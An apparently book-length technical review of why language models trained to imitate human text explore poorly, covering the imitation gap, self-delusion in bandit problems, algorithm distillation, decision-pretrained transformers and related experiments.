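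But the objective does not determine how a model arrives at its predictions. The next line of a detective story depends on what the detective has found out, so a model that keeps track of this will predict the line better. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models can represent the beliefs and goals of the people who produce text, without being trained to act in an environment. A model that has learned how people behave when they lack information could imitate that behaviour when it lacks information itself.

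The training objective also doesn't determine what a model does in situations that human text rarely describes. Few people have written down a hundred button presses with the reward after each one, so a language model playing a bandit game has to generalize from other kinds of text. Knowing that it reproduces those texts well isn't enough to predict how it will generalize. The premise that models are trained to imitate human text is accurate for pretraining, but we can predict less about agents from it than it seems.

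### What writers leave out

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) states the second premise, that most training data show the outcome of a decision process but not the process itself. In its experiments, a small model trained on records of searches, including dead ends, solved 51.27% of new number puzzles, while one trained only on the best solutions solved 25.73%. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern for school mathematics. Pretraining on mistakes followed by corrections raised accuracy, whereas a model pretrained on error-free solutions hardly improved even when it could compare 32 candidate continuations.

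*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) starts from the assumption that web text is a compressed version of the thinking behind it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) measured how often some of that thinking appears in mathematical web pages. They had a language model classify 200,000 randomly chosen documents from two large collections by whether they showed behaviours such as checking a result (verification) and giving up an approach that isn't working (backtracking). Both were infrequent. Mathematics may be an extreme case, though, since mathematicians conventionally present a finished argument.

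Other kinds of writing do record the search. A debugging thread on a programming forum often opens with a list of things the writer has already tried, continues with suggestions that fail, and ends with the fix. Laboratory notebooks record failed runs alongside successful ones. Even if such records made up only one token in a thousand of a ten-trillion-token training set, the training set would still contain ten billion tokens of them. The premise therefore has to be that these records are too rare or too incomplete to shape what a model does by default.

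A more plausible complaint is that human text leaves out much of the exploration behind it. Someone who writes "I've already tried reinstalling it" may be summarizing an afternoon of work, and the person who answers may recognize the fault at once from experience the thread doesn't mention. Most laboratory notebooks are never published, and published articles concentrate on the experiments that worked. A complete record has a drawback too, because a model that imitates it copies the demonstrator's bad habits. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that models trained on search records learned the inefficiencies in them.

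The count by Gandhi and colleagues does not cover forums or notebooks, so it doesn't show how much search a general pretraining collection contains. Researchers could test the premise by checking whether models explore better in debugging, where people often write down failed attempts, than in equally difficult tasks where they seldom do.

### The two doors and the imitation gap

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the door with the prize earns 1 point, and looking behind the doors first loses 0.1 points. The demonstrator already knows where the prize is, so they open that door without looking and earn 1 point every time. Over many demonstrations, they open each door about half the time.

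The imitator sees the same two doors but doesn't know where the prize is. A perfect imitator never looks first, because no demonstrator did, so it opens each door with probability 0.5 and earns 0.5 on average. An agent that looked first would always find the prize and earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Neither more demonstrations nor a larger model would help, because an even split is already the best prediction the imitator can make from its observations. Reducing the penalty for looking to 0.001 would not help either, because the demonstrator would still have no reason to look, so the demonstrations would stay the same.

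Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, introduced the term imitation gap for the difference between what the demonstrator does and what the imitator learns to do. They proved a general version of the result:

$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

Here s is the full situation, o is the part the imitator can see, and π gives the probability of each action a. The imitator's probability for an action is the demonstrator's probability, averaged over the situations that look the same to the imitator. At the doors, the demonstrator opens the left door with probability 1 in half the situations and 0 in the other half, so the imitator opens it with probability 0.5. The demonstrator never looks in either half, so the imitator's probability of looking is 0.

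The imitator earns 0.5 less than the demonstrator. Of this, 0.1 is unavoidable because the imitator doesn't know where the prize is. It loses the other 0.4 because it guesses when it could have looked.

Imitation fails differently when the search is longer. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent that can see only a short distance starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The demonstrator knows which end. A sensible agent without that knowledge would pick a direction, walk until it could see the end, and turn round if the goal wasn't there. The imitator instead steps left or right at random until one end comes into view.

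If each end is ten steps away and the agent can see one step ahead, the sensible agent needs 19 steps on average. The imitator needs 91, because a random walk takes 81 steps on average to get nine steps from its start. This dithering is the opposite of early commitment, so the imitation gap alone can explain why an agent fails to look for information, but not why it settles on one option.

Gao applied the same reasoning to language models in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. An imitator asks questions as often as its demonstrators did, regardless of how much information it has. Otherwise, it guesses the missing facts and acts as confidently as if it had observed them. Suppose 20% of the demonstrators at the doors don't know where the prize is and look first. The imitator will look 20% of the time, guess the rest of the time, and earn 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 on average.

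Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators will gather information it doesn't need. A difference in skill can also cause a mismatch, even when no facts are hidden. Gao gives the example of a model that uses an available calculator too rarely because it imitates people who are better at mental arithmetic.

### A test with mathematical reasoning

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested a language model that imitated a better-informed copy of itself. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before answering. The researchers collected 800 correct answers it wrote when given only the problem and 800 it wrote when also given a full solution, then trained one copy of the model on each set.

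The better-informed answers were about 2,000 tokens long instead of 12,000 and contained far less doubt. In a separate comparison on 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per answer without the solution and 9 times with it. The table gives the trained copies' scores, in per cent, on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
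|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Answers written without the solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every answer in both sets was correct, so the copy did not get worse by learning mistakes. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of expressed uncertainty, which normally helps the model notice that its approach is wrong. The difference in length could also explain the drop, because a copy that learns from short answers may learn to stop early.

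The experiment also differs from exploration in an environment. The better-informed copy's extra information was the result of a calculation that the imitator could in principle have done itself, whereas in the doors example an agent can't work out where the prize is by thinking alone.

Some methods of this kind had shown better results, including faster improvement than training on reward alone. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues re-examined two of them in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026), using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and came largely from overfitting or from transferring reasoning habits the model already had. Imitating a better-informed copy of itself is therefore an unreliable way for a model to learn what to do without the extra information, though it is not always harmful.

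### When imitation can still lead to a search

Text often shows how much its writer knew, which considerably weakens the third premise. Someone who begins with "I have no idea which door it is" will probably look first. If all of the uninformed 20% in the earlier example begin this way and nobody else does, a perfect imitator that starts from the same words looks every time and earns 0.9. Hints in bandit prompts may work like this, although in 2024 a hint alone did not stop GPT-4 from committing early.

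The door game is also an unusually hard case because it ends after one choice. If the prize stayed behind the same door for ten rounds, an imitator that guessed wrong in the first round could still win the other nine. Every choice in a bandit problem also provides information, even if the agent wasn't trying to learn. But the agent has to interpret that information correctly, and a model trained on demonstrations can misread its own choices.

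### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize, so anyone who sees the demonstrator reach for box 1 can infer that the prize is there. A model that learns to predict such demonstrations also learns this inference, which is correct as long as the model only watches.

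The problem arises when the model makes the choice itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random, and this choice becomes part of the history from which it makes its next prediction. In all the demonstrations, the prize was in box 1 whenever the demonstrator chose that box. The model therefore predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its random choice provided no evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

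The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which in the theory of causation means setting something from outside. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but not if someone pushed the needle down, because then the weather didn't cause the reading. Likewise, the demonstrator's choice is evidence of where the prize is because knowledge of the prize caused it, but the model's own choice is not, because the model chose without that knowledge.

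Let θ stand for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the result. A model that treats its action as ordinary evidence updates its beliefs like this:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Treating the action as an intervention, written do(a), removes one factor:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The missing factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that a demonstrator who knew θ would have chosen a. The calculation should include it only when a demonstrator, rather than the model, chose the action. Without it, the model's belief about the boxes stays at one half until it observes what is inside.

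### How self-delusion leads to early commitment

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a bandit problem with five options. The best option gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time and each other option 10% of the time.

Suppose an imitator starts with no idea which option is best, tries option 3 and gets nothing. Judging by the result alone, the probability that option 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the imitator also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises instead:

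$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.15}{0.45} \approx 33\%$$

A demonstrator is six times as likely to choose option 3 if it is the best option as if it is not. Getting no reward from option 3 is one-third as likely if it is the best. Together, the choice and the missing reward double the odds that option 3 is the best, relative to any other single option. The same choice followed by a reward would have multiplied those odds by 18. Every choice therefore strengthens the imitator's belief that the option it chose is the best, whatever the result.

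The simulation shows the effect in three 20-round games with each method, where option 1 was the best. When the imitator treated its own choices as evidence, it chose option 3 in 19 rounds of one game and option 2 in 14 rounds of another, and settled on option 1 in the third. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried several options in every game and ended up mostly choosing option 1. Three games prove little by themselves, but the arithmetic explains why they went this way. The two games in which the imitator mostly chose a worse option look like the suffix failures that Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted in GPT-4.

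The successful method amounts to Thompson sampling. The imitator draws a possible value of θ from its current beliefs and does what the demonstrator would do if that value were true. This is a serious exception to the third premise, because copying the demonstrator in this example produces good exploration even though the demonstrator never explores in order to learn. The exception covers tasks in which ordinary actions are informative, but not the doors example, where looking is a separate action that a well-informed demonstrator never takes.

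Ordinary pretraining does not teach a model to make this distinction. In recorded demonstrations, the demonstrator chose every action, so the training histories never contain the model's own uninformed choices. Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure in which the model predicts the demonstrator's action and then acts. A demonstrator who knows θ then states what the right action would have been, and training raises the probability of that answer. Since the history now contains actions that the model chose without access to θ, the model learns not to treat them as evidence about θ. The procedure requires a demonstrator throughout training, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered achieving the same result from recordings alone an open problem.

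It is uncertain how much self-delusion contributes to the failures of current agents. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal a lot about the hidden fact, as a long list of rewards does. The frequency bias of the smallest Gemma 2 model looks like self-delusion, since repeating a poor choice made the model more likely to choose it again. But plain copying would produce the same pattern, and the 27B model mostly lacked the bias.

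A more direct test would show a model the same list of choices and rewards twice, describing the choices once as those of an expert who knew the best option and once as random. A model that reasons correctly should treat the expert's choices, but not the random ones, as evidence of which option is best. If it also treated its own earlier choices as an expert's, that would be good evidence of self-delusion.

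### Whether later training removes the defect

Reward training can reinforce only what the model tries, and imitation affects what it tries. Weihs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one door has a combination lock and the rest are unlocked. In the four-door version, one unlocked door hides a reward of 2 and the other two each hide a penalty of 2. The demonstrator knows which door has the reward and opens it. An imitator without this knowledge opens one of the three at random and loses 2/3 on average.

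The agent would do better to learn the code for the locked door, since the code never changes and opening the door always gives a reward of 1. But an agent that starts by imitating has learned to ignore the lock, and if the code is long, it has almost no chance of entering it by accident. In this game, imitation followed by training on reward is worse than training on reward alone. Weihs and colleagues also point out that this order of training has worked remarkably well elsewhere, including in Go and robotics, so the game shows that imitating first can hurt, but not that it usually does.

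Gandhi and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in language models. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Qwen had checked its results and backtracked from the start, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers explain the gap by arguing that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful attempts.

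Brief training on examples of these behaviours was enough for Llama to match or exceed Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the same behaviours also worked. These results support the idea that gaps in the pretraining text limit what later training can achieve, but they are also evidence that the defect is not permanent.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) offer a more optimistic theory in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. They found that models that predict what successful agents do can be too cautious. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with diamonds win, so two thirds of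 all winners started with hearts. A model that copies the winners therefore starts with hearts two thirds of the time, even though it would keep choosing diamonds and always win if it started with diamonds.

A similar error could discourage exploration, because gathering information is worth the effort only if the agent then uses it. If most people in the training text look something up and then ignore it, a model may treat looking things up as a sign of failure.

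Retraining on the model's own successes removes the error. The probability of starting with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one round, then to 2/3, then to 4/5, and approaches 1 with further rounds. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this retraining leads to an optimal strategy if the model initially gives every action some probability.

The two-door example does not meet that condition of the optimistic theory. A perfect imitator of well-informed demonstrators looks with probability 0, so retraining it on its successes will never teach it to look. A real language model gives almost any action some probability, but if it looks once in a million attempts, it will need about a million attempts to see the first benefit. Limited data can make a rare action even rarer. If demonstrators look once in a hundred cases and the model sees 20 cases, there is an 82% chance that none of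 them includes a look.

Retraining may also fix a model's beliefs without improving its search. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on demonstrations by experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings for the other five changed each game and were known only to the experts. The trained model wrongly expected the lock to open once it had flipped the switches. Retraining it on its own attempts reduced this delusion about eightfold, but its accuracy in finding the solution rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

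Gao expects training on reward to help, because an agent earns the most reward when its confidence matches its knowledge. However, the usual procedure penalizes a model for moving away from its imitation-trained starting point, and it penalizes asking more questions as much as any other change. Experiments by Kim and colleagues give some support to Gao's expectation. When they trained Qwen3-8B on reward with its reasoning mode switched off, it quickly began to express more uncertainty and write longer answers, without being shown examples of this behaviour during that training, and its training score rose.

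### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a broader case against relying on human data. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can go much further on its own, partly because good human data are running out and don't contain theorems or scientific breakthroughs that no one has made yet. They also observe that the strong expectations models learn from human data reduced the need for exploration, so researchers turned away from older methods that used optimism or curiosity to make agents try new actions.

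Silver and Sutton illustrate the limit of imitating human text with an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits. People replaced such explanations by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that agents will have to do the same. They want agents to act over long periods and to learn from measurable effects in the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of from people's opinions of an action before its effects are seen.

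This argument is mainly about the limits of what a model can know. An agent that ignores the second of two buttons has a more basic problem, since human text contains plenty of advice to try both. Silver and Sutton also do not claim that starting from human data limits a system permanently. Imitation was a good start for at least one system, AlphaProof, which is their main example. This Google DeepMind system for proving theorems began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more through trial and error.

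Sutton objects to imitation more strongly in the interview with Patel. Sutton argues that imitation provides no goal, and that without a goal no action is right or wrong, so later experience has nothing to build on. Patel replies that imitation lets a model get some answers right, which gives reward training successes to reinforce. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel adds that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum, and compares human data to fossil fuels, a necessary stage on the way to something better.

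The door examples suggest that Patel's reply works when imitation makes the useful action reasonably likely, but that Sutton's pessimism is justified when the demonstrators never took that action, as with looking behind the doors or entering the code. In those cases, imitation gives reward training almost nothing to reinforce.

Silver and Sutton have both since restated their views. *The Shape of the Ask* cites an April 2026 interview in which Silver called dependence on human data a fundamental limit. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Not all critics of Silver and Sutton defend imitation. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts their forecast of agents that learn from experience and disputes only their claim to know how to make such agents follow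 human wishes.

### Mathematical discoveries as an objection

Mathematical results from 2026 contradict the claim in Silver and Sutton's 2025 chapter that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample.

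A model first trained on human text can evidently find things that no human had written down. The discoveries are also evidence against the fourth premise, at least in mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on huge numbers of attempts.

These results are weaker evidence about agents that have to gather information from their surroundings. Sutton said in the interview, before these results, that a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to observe the consequences of actions in the world. A system that fails at a proof loses only computing time and can start afresh, whereas an agent that opens a wrong door or wastes a laboratory measurement uses up something it can't get back.

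Many attempts can also make up for poor exploration within each one, as separate short runs did in the search tasks. If each attempt commits early to one approach and has a 1% chance of picking one that works, a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. A finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it, so we can't use it to judge how efficiently the model searched.

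### Other possible causes

Early commitment may have causes that have little to do with human text. One is that agents have trouble using a long history. An agent that loses track of what it has tried will miss untested options, even if it would choose well with a clear record. This was part of GPT-4.1's problem in the grid maps, where an up-to-date list of cells helped it greatly. But a long history can't explain early commitment in the delegation test, where the whole record was a few numbers for each of two peers.

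Instruction tuning and training on human preferences may also narrow a model's answers. A pretrained model spreads its probability over many continuations because human writers differ. Further training towards answers people prefer can concentrate the probability on a few of them, which in a bandit game could mean pressing the same button repeatedly. The small effect of temperature on GPT-4 fits this explanation, since raising the temperature changes little when one answer has nearly all the probability. However, the effect would be just as small if pretraining had already made the model that certain.

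Reward training can itself reduce exploration when its tasks don't require any. *Look Before You Leap* found that Qwen3-4B lost coverage after this kind of training. The model's pretraining was the same before and after, so pretraining can't explain the loss.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by giving the same bandit problem to a pretrained model and to its versions after each later stage of training. If imitating human text is the main cause, the pretrained model should already commit early. If a later stage narrows the model's answers or discourages exploration, the problem should appear or get worse after that stage. The comparison would need care because a pretrained model often doesn't follow instructions and may continue the prompt instead of playing the game.

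## Imitation that does teach exploration

In the two-door example, a perfect imitator never looks for the prize because its demonstrator already knew where it was. If the demonstrator starts without that knowledge, it has to search, and a perfect imitator will search too. The imitation gap then disappears because the demonstrator based each action on the same history that the imitator sees.

Suppose the demonstrator is UCB in the earlier game with options A and B. After the bad start, in which A fails and B succeeds, UCB returns to A on the seventh choice even if B has succeeded every time. In UCB's games, A always follows that history, so a model trained on many of them learns to return to A as well. An expert who knows the best option chooses it in every round, so a model trained on the expert's games gets no examples of switching.

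### Copying a learning algorithm

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, turned this idea into a general method with two steps:

1. Run a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and save everything it did on each, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
2. Train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it.

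The second step minimizes this quantity:

$$-\sum_{n} \sum_{t} \ln P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here a_t is the action the algorithm took at step t of task n, o_t is what it observed then, and h_{t−1} is the history through step t−1, including rewards. This is the language model pretraining objective with actions in place of words.

The source algorithm learns by changing its weights, so it usually behaves a little better in its fortieth attempt at a task than in its thirtieth. To predict the algorithm's next action accurately, the transformer has to infer from the earlier attempts how well the algorithm was doing and what it would have learned since. After training, the transformer's weights stay fixed. On a new task it starts with an empty history, acts, adds the result to the history, and predicts what an algorithm with that experience would do next.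 Because more experience went with better actions in training, the transformer's actions improve from one attempt to the next.

This works only if the transformer's input includes enough history to show the improvement. Laskin and colleagues varied the length of this history in a task where the agent searches a dark room for invisible objects. The first signs of learning appeared when the history covered about one attempt, and nearly optimal learning required two to four attempts.

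Laskin and colleagues also trained the same network on expert behaviour alone, which gives a clean test of what imitation can teach. In a bandit problem with ten options, the transformer trained on UCB's histories did nearly as well as UCB, while the one trained on experts did poorly. In the dark rooms and a three-dimensional maze, the expert-trained network failed to explore in most settings. When they gave both networks a record of mediocre play to start from, the expert-trained one stayed at about that level, while the history-trained one improved until it was close to optimal.

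A transformer trained to imitate a learning algorithm can even learn faster than the algorithm itself. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from some of the algorithms' learning histories, so that each attempt was noticeably better than the one before. The transformer trained on these thinned histories needed fewer attempts to learn than the source algorithm, although the source algorithms reached slightly better final results.

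### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model can learn to explore even when its training targets come from someone who knows the answer. They trained what they call a decision-pretrained transformer as follows:

1. Draw a random task, such as a bandit problem with five options, and note which option is best.
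2. Produce a record of choices and rewards on that task, for instance by choosing options at random.
3. Train the transformer to name the best option from the record, and from every shorter version of the record.

On a new task, the record starts empty. In each round, a program draws an option from the transformer's probabilities and adds the choice and its reward to the record. Over 500 rounds, the transformer's regret was about as low as that of UCB and Thompson sampling, though its training neither rewarded nor demonstrated exploration as such.

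This happens because the record of past attempts doesn't show with certainty which option is better. Suppose the game with options A and B has a large number of training tasks, in which each option's success rate is drawn at random, with every rate equally likely. Among the tasks whose record shows one failure for A and one success for B, A is still the better option in one out of six, so the transformer's best possible prediction gives A a probability of 1/6. An agent that samples from this prediction chooses A again one time in six, as Thompson sampling does.

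The random draw is essential. Suppose the agent always took the option with the highest probability, and B succeeded in 40% of a long run of trials. After its single failure, A would have only about a 36% chance of being better than B, so the agent would keep choosing B even though A's true success rate is 60%. The same weights therefore produce Thompson sampling at temperature 1 and early commitment at temperature 0.

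### What the proof assumes

Lee and colleagues proved that their method is equivalent to posterior sampling, the extension of Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps, if four conditions hold:

- The trained model matches the probabilities in its training data exactly.
- The training data cover every situation and record for which the model has to make a prediction.
- Each action in a training record depends only on what had happened up to then, and not on hidden knowledge of the task.
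- In tasks with several steps, the model also sees the earlier situations in the current attempt and the best action for each. The experiments left this out as an approximation, and in bandit problems it makes no difference.

The third condition rules out the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. The factor P(a | θ) causes that error, but if whoever produced the record didn't know the hidden fact θ, the factor is the same for every θ and drops out of the calculation. The model can then treat actions as ordinary evidence without being misled.

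Lee and colleagues also broke the condition by mixing expert choices into the training records. When tested on fixed records of the same kind, the resulting model behaved like the opposite of UCB, avoiding options with little data. This is sensible when experts made many of the choices, because an option they chose often is probably good. But it would be a poor way to play a new game, where the model itself made all the earlier choices.

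Training on the best action still can't teach a model to look first in the doors example, because looking first is never the best action there and so never appears as a training target. A model could learn to look from the history of a learning algorithm, but only if that algorithm had tried looking and learned that it was useful.

Knowing the best action for every training task is a demanding requirement, but Lee and colleagues could relax it. In a dark-room task, they took the targets from agents trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and the results were about as good. In another experiment, the transformer had much lower regret than the algorithm that produced its training records. That algorithm was a version of Thompson sampling that ignored a relation between the options' rewards, which the transformer learned to use. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) develops a more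 general theory of this kind of training, with Lee and colleagues' method as a special case.

### Language models trained on UCB's games

The networks in these experiments learned from simulated tasks, not from human text. Language models can also learn from a demonstrator that explores, as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model did when it copied UCB's choices. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of learning over a wider range of tasks and compared it with helping the model while it plays.

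The BanditBench benchmark has 16 bandit problems. Each has 5 or 20 options, which are either videos with meaningless two-letter names or clothes with descriptive names. The rewards vary in type and difficulty. In two further tasks, the agent gets a description of a new user each round and recommends one of 10 or 30 films. The simulated ratings are derived from real ones, and the best film differs between users.

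To help the model during play, a program calculates the two parts of the UCB index for each option, so the model only has to add them and pick the option with the highest total. Nie and colleagues also tried putting five example games played by UCB into the prompt, and fine-tuning the model's weights on UCB games, using 50 for the bandit problems and 200 for the film tasks.

The table gives win rates for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. An agent wins a comparison if it earned significantly more reward than another agent on the same task over 30 runs, and a difference that isn't significant counts as no win. UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons on the bandit problems, and a version adapted to the film tasks won 96.4% on those.

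| Help or training | Flash, bandits | Pro, bandits | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, full history | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Summary of the history | 34.8% | 60.0% | – | – |
| Calculated UCB values | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |
| Example games, full history | 27.5% | 39.1% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Example games, condensed history | 50.2% | 56.4% | 60.7% | 25.0% |
| Fine-tuning, full history | 65.6% | – | 28.6% | – |
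| Fine-tuning, condensed history | 28.3% | – | 89.3% | – |

In the film tasks, the condensed history contains the calculated UCB values. For the bandit problems, the paper describes it as a summary in the text but as calculated values in the table.

On the bandit problems, the calculated values helped no more than a plain summary. With the values, Flash chose the best option in only 16.8% of 1,000 rounds on the problems with rewards of 0 or 1, compared with 65.0% for UCB. Flash only had to add and compare the values, so this looks like another gap between knowing and doing. The values made a much larger difference in the film tasks, where the model could hardly have calculated them itself.

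After fine-tuning, Flash outperformed every version of the larger Pro model in both kinds of task. Nie and colleagues also fitted curves to the regret and found that fine-tuned Flash could achieve regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For the two small Gemma models, which they did not fine-tune, regret mostly grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

It is unclear why fine-tuning on bandits worked so much better with the full history than with a summary. Nie et al. suggest that the full history contains richer information, but a summary contains everything UCB uses. A win rate also measures only how often an agent did better, not by how much or whether it explored more. The models that Chen et al. trained on UCB's choices could beat UCB by exploring less.

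Nie and colleagues distinguish their method from behaviour cloning because the model copies UCB, whose choices change as it learns. The method differs in its demonstrator but uses the same training objective as behaviour cloning.

### Learning from records of experiments

UCB explores by choosing among options that also give rewards. A scientist often has separate actions for gathering information, like the "look" action in the doors example. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether imitation can teach these too.

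Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to imitate a demonstrator without ever letting the agent act during training. In their main environment, five variables called A to E influence one another in a way that changes with every game. The agent first has five steps to experiment, and in each it sets one variable to a high or low value and observes the effect on the others. It then has to make a particular variable as large as possible. The demonstrator sets each variable once, works out the connections from the results, and takes the best action.

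In the training games, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test games, E depended most strongly on D or on variables that acted through D. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. It chose the best action more often than simple rules did, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value. When the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing, performance fell sharply, so the agent depended on what it learned from its own interventions.

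A harder version had ten variables, and the agent was told which five mattered. It learned to experiment on exactly those five, including in combinations that had never occurred in training. It did not have to decide when to stop, because every game had enough steps reserved for all the relevant experiments and experimenting did not reduce the reward. The agent therefore learned what to test and how to use the results, but not how to weigh information against reward, which is the difficulty in a bandit problem.

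### An expert who stops too soon

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction. Instead of training it further, they put four example games in its prompt. In each game, one of colour, shape or texture matters, but the player isn't told which. The player earns a reward for choosing an object that is unique in that respect. Before choosing, the player can change an object's colour, shape or texture to test which one matters.

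The four examples covered only two of the three properties, and the test game used the third. Chinchilla could solve that game if the examples included explanations of the results or written-out reasoning, and was most reliable when they included both. In the main experiment, the demonstrator always tested colour, shape and texture in that order, even after finding the right property.

Chinchilla did worse when the demonstrator stopped experimenting as soon as it succeeded. The drop was drastic when texture was the property missing from the examples. If colour matters, such a demonstrator succeeds on the first test, and if shape matters, on the second. The examples therefore never showed anyone failing twice in a row or testing texture, and the player has to do both in the test game. The demonstrator that kept testing after it succeeded wasted effort, but its examples showed all three tests.

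Agents can learn to explore by imitating demonstrations that stop testing early, if the demonstrations are varied enough. In a visual version of the game, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert that also stopped testing once it had succeeded. These agents learned the game well, with the help of explanations they had to predict during training. They had seen a very large number of games instead of four, and the games were not limited to two of the properties. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that more examples might have been enough for Chinchilla.

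Human text has some of the same weakness, since people usually stop looking when they find what they need. If the first suggested fix works, a forum thread contains no second attempt. Many threads together can still show what to do after one failure, or after five, as long as some of the writers had that many fixes fail.

### Written-out searches

*Stream of Search* provides the clearest evidence that records of failure can be useful in training. As described earlier, a small model trained on searches with their dead ends solved about twice as many number puzzles as one trained on the best solutions. The comparison is stronger than those scores suggest because the model trained on searches saw fewer correct solutions. Gandhi and colleagues generated its 500,000 searches with 12 simple strategies, which found a solution only 57% of the time, so it saw about 285,000 correct solutions, compared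 with 500,000 for the other model.

The model's searches did not closely match any one of the 12 strategies. At first it solved slightly fewer puzzles than the strategies did on average, partly because it had to do the arithmetic itself. Further training on its own successful searches, or with a reward for short and correct ones, improved the way of searching it had learned by imitation and raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training puzzles that the strategies had failed on when the data were made, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 could solve.

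*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) builds on this by inserting each step of the best solution into a failed search that had missed it, then letting the model continue from there. The resulting training text shows how a search like the model's own could have reached the answer.

A number puzzle has no hidden facts, however. The model can calculate the result of any step, and the only consequence of a dead end is extra text. Backing out of a wrong calculation is related to exploring an unfamiliar environment, but the experiment does not show that learning to do the first teaches a model to do the second.

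### Adding the consequences of other actions

Ordinary demonstrations also don't show what would have happened if the demonstrator had done something else. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this information without using rewards. At each point in an expert's demonstration, the language model proposes several alternative actions, and a program carries them out and records the results. On a shopping site, the result might be an error message or a page with the wrong product.

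They use these results in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the result of each action before it learns to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model sees the results of both the expert's action and an alternative, and explains in writing why the expert's was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

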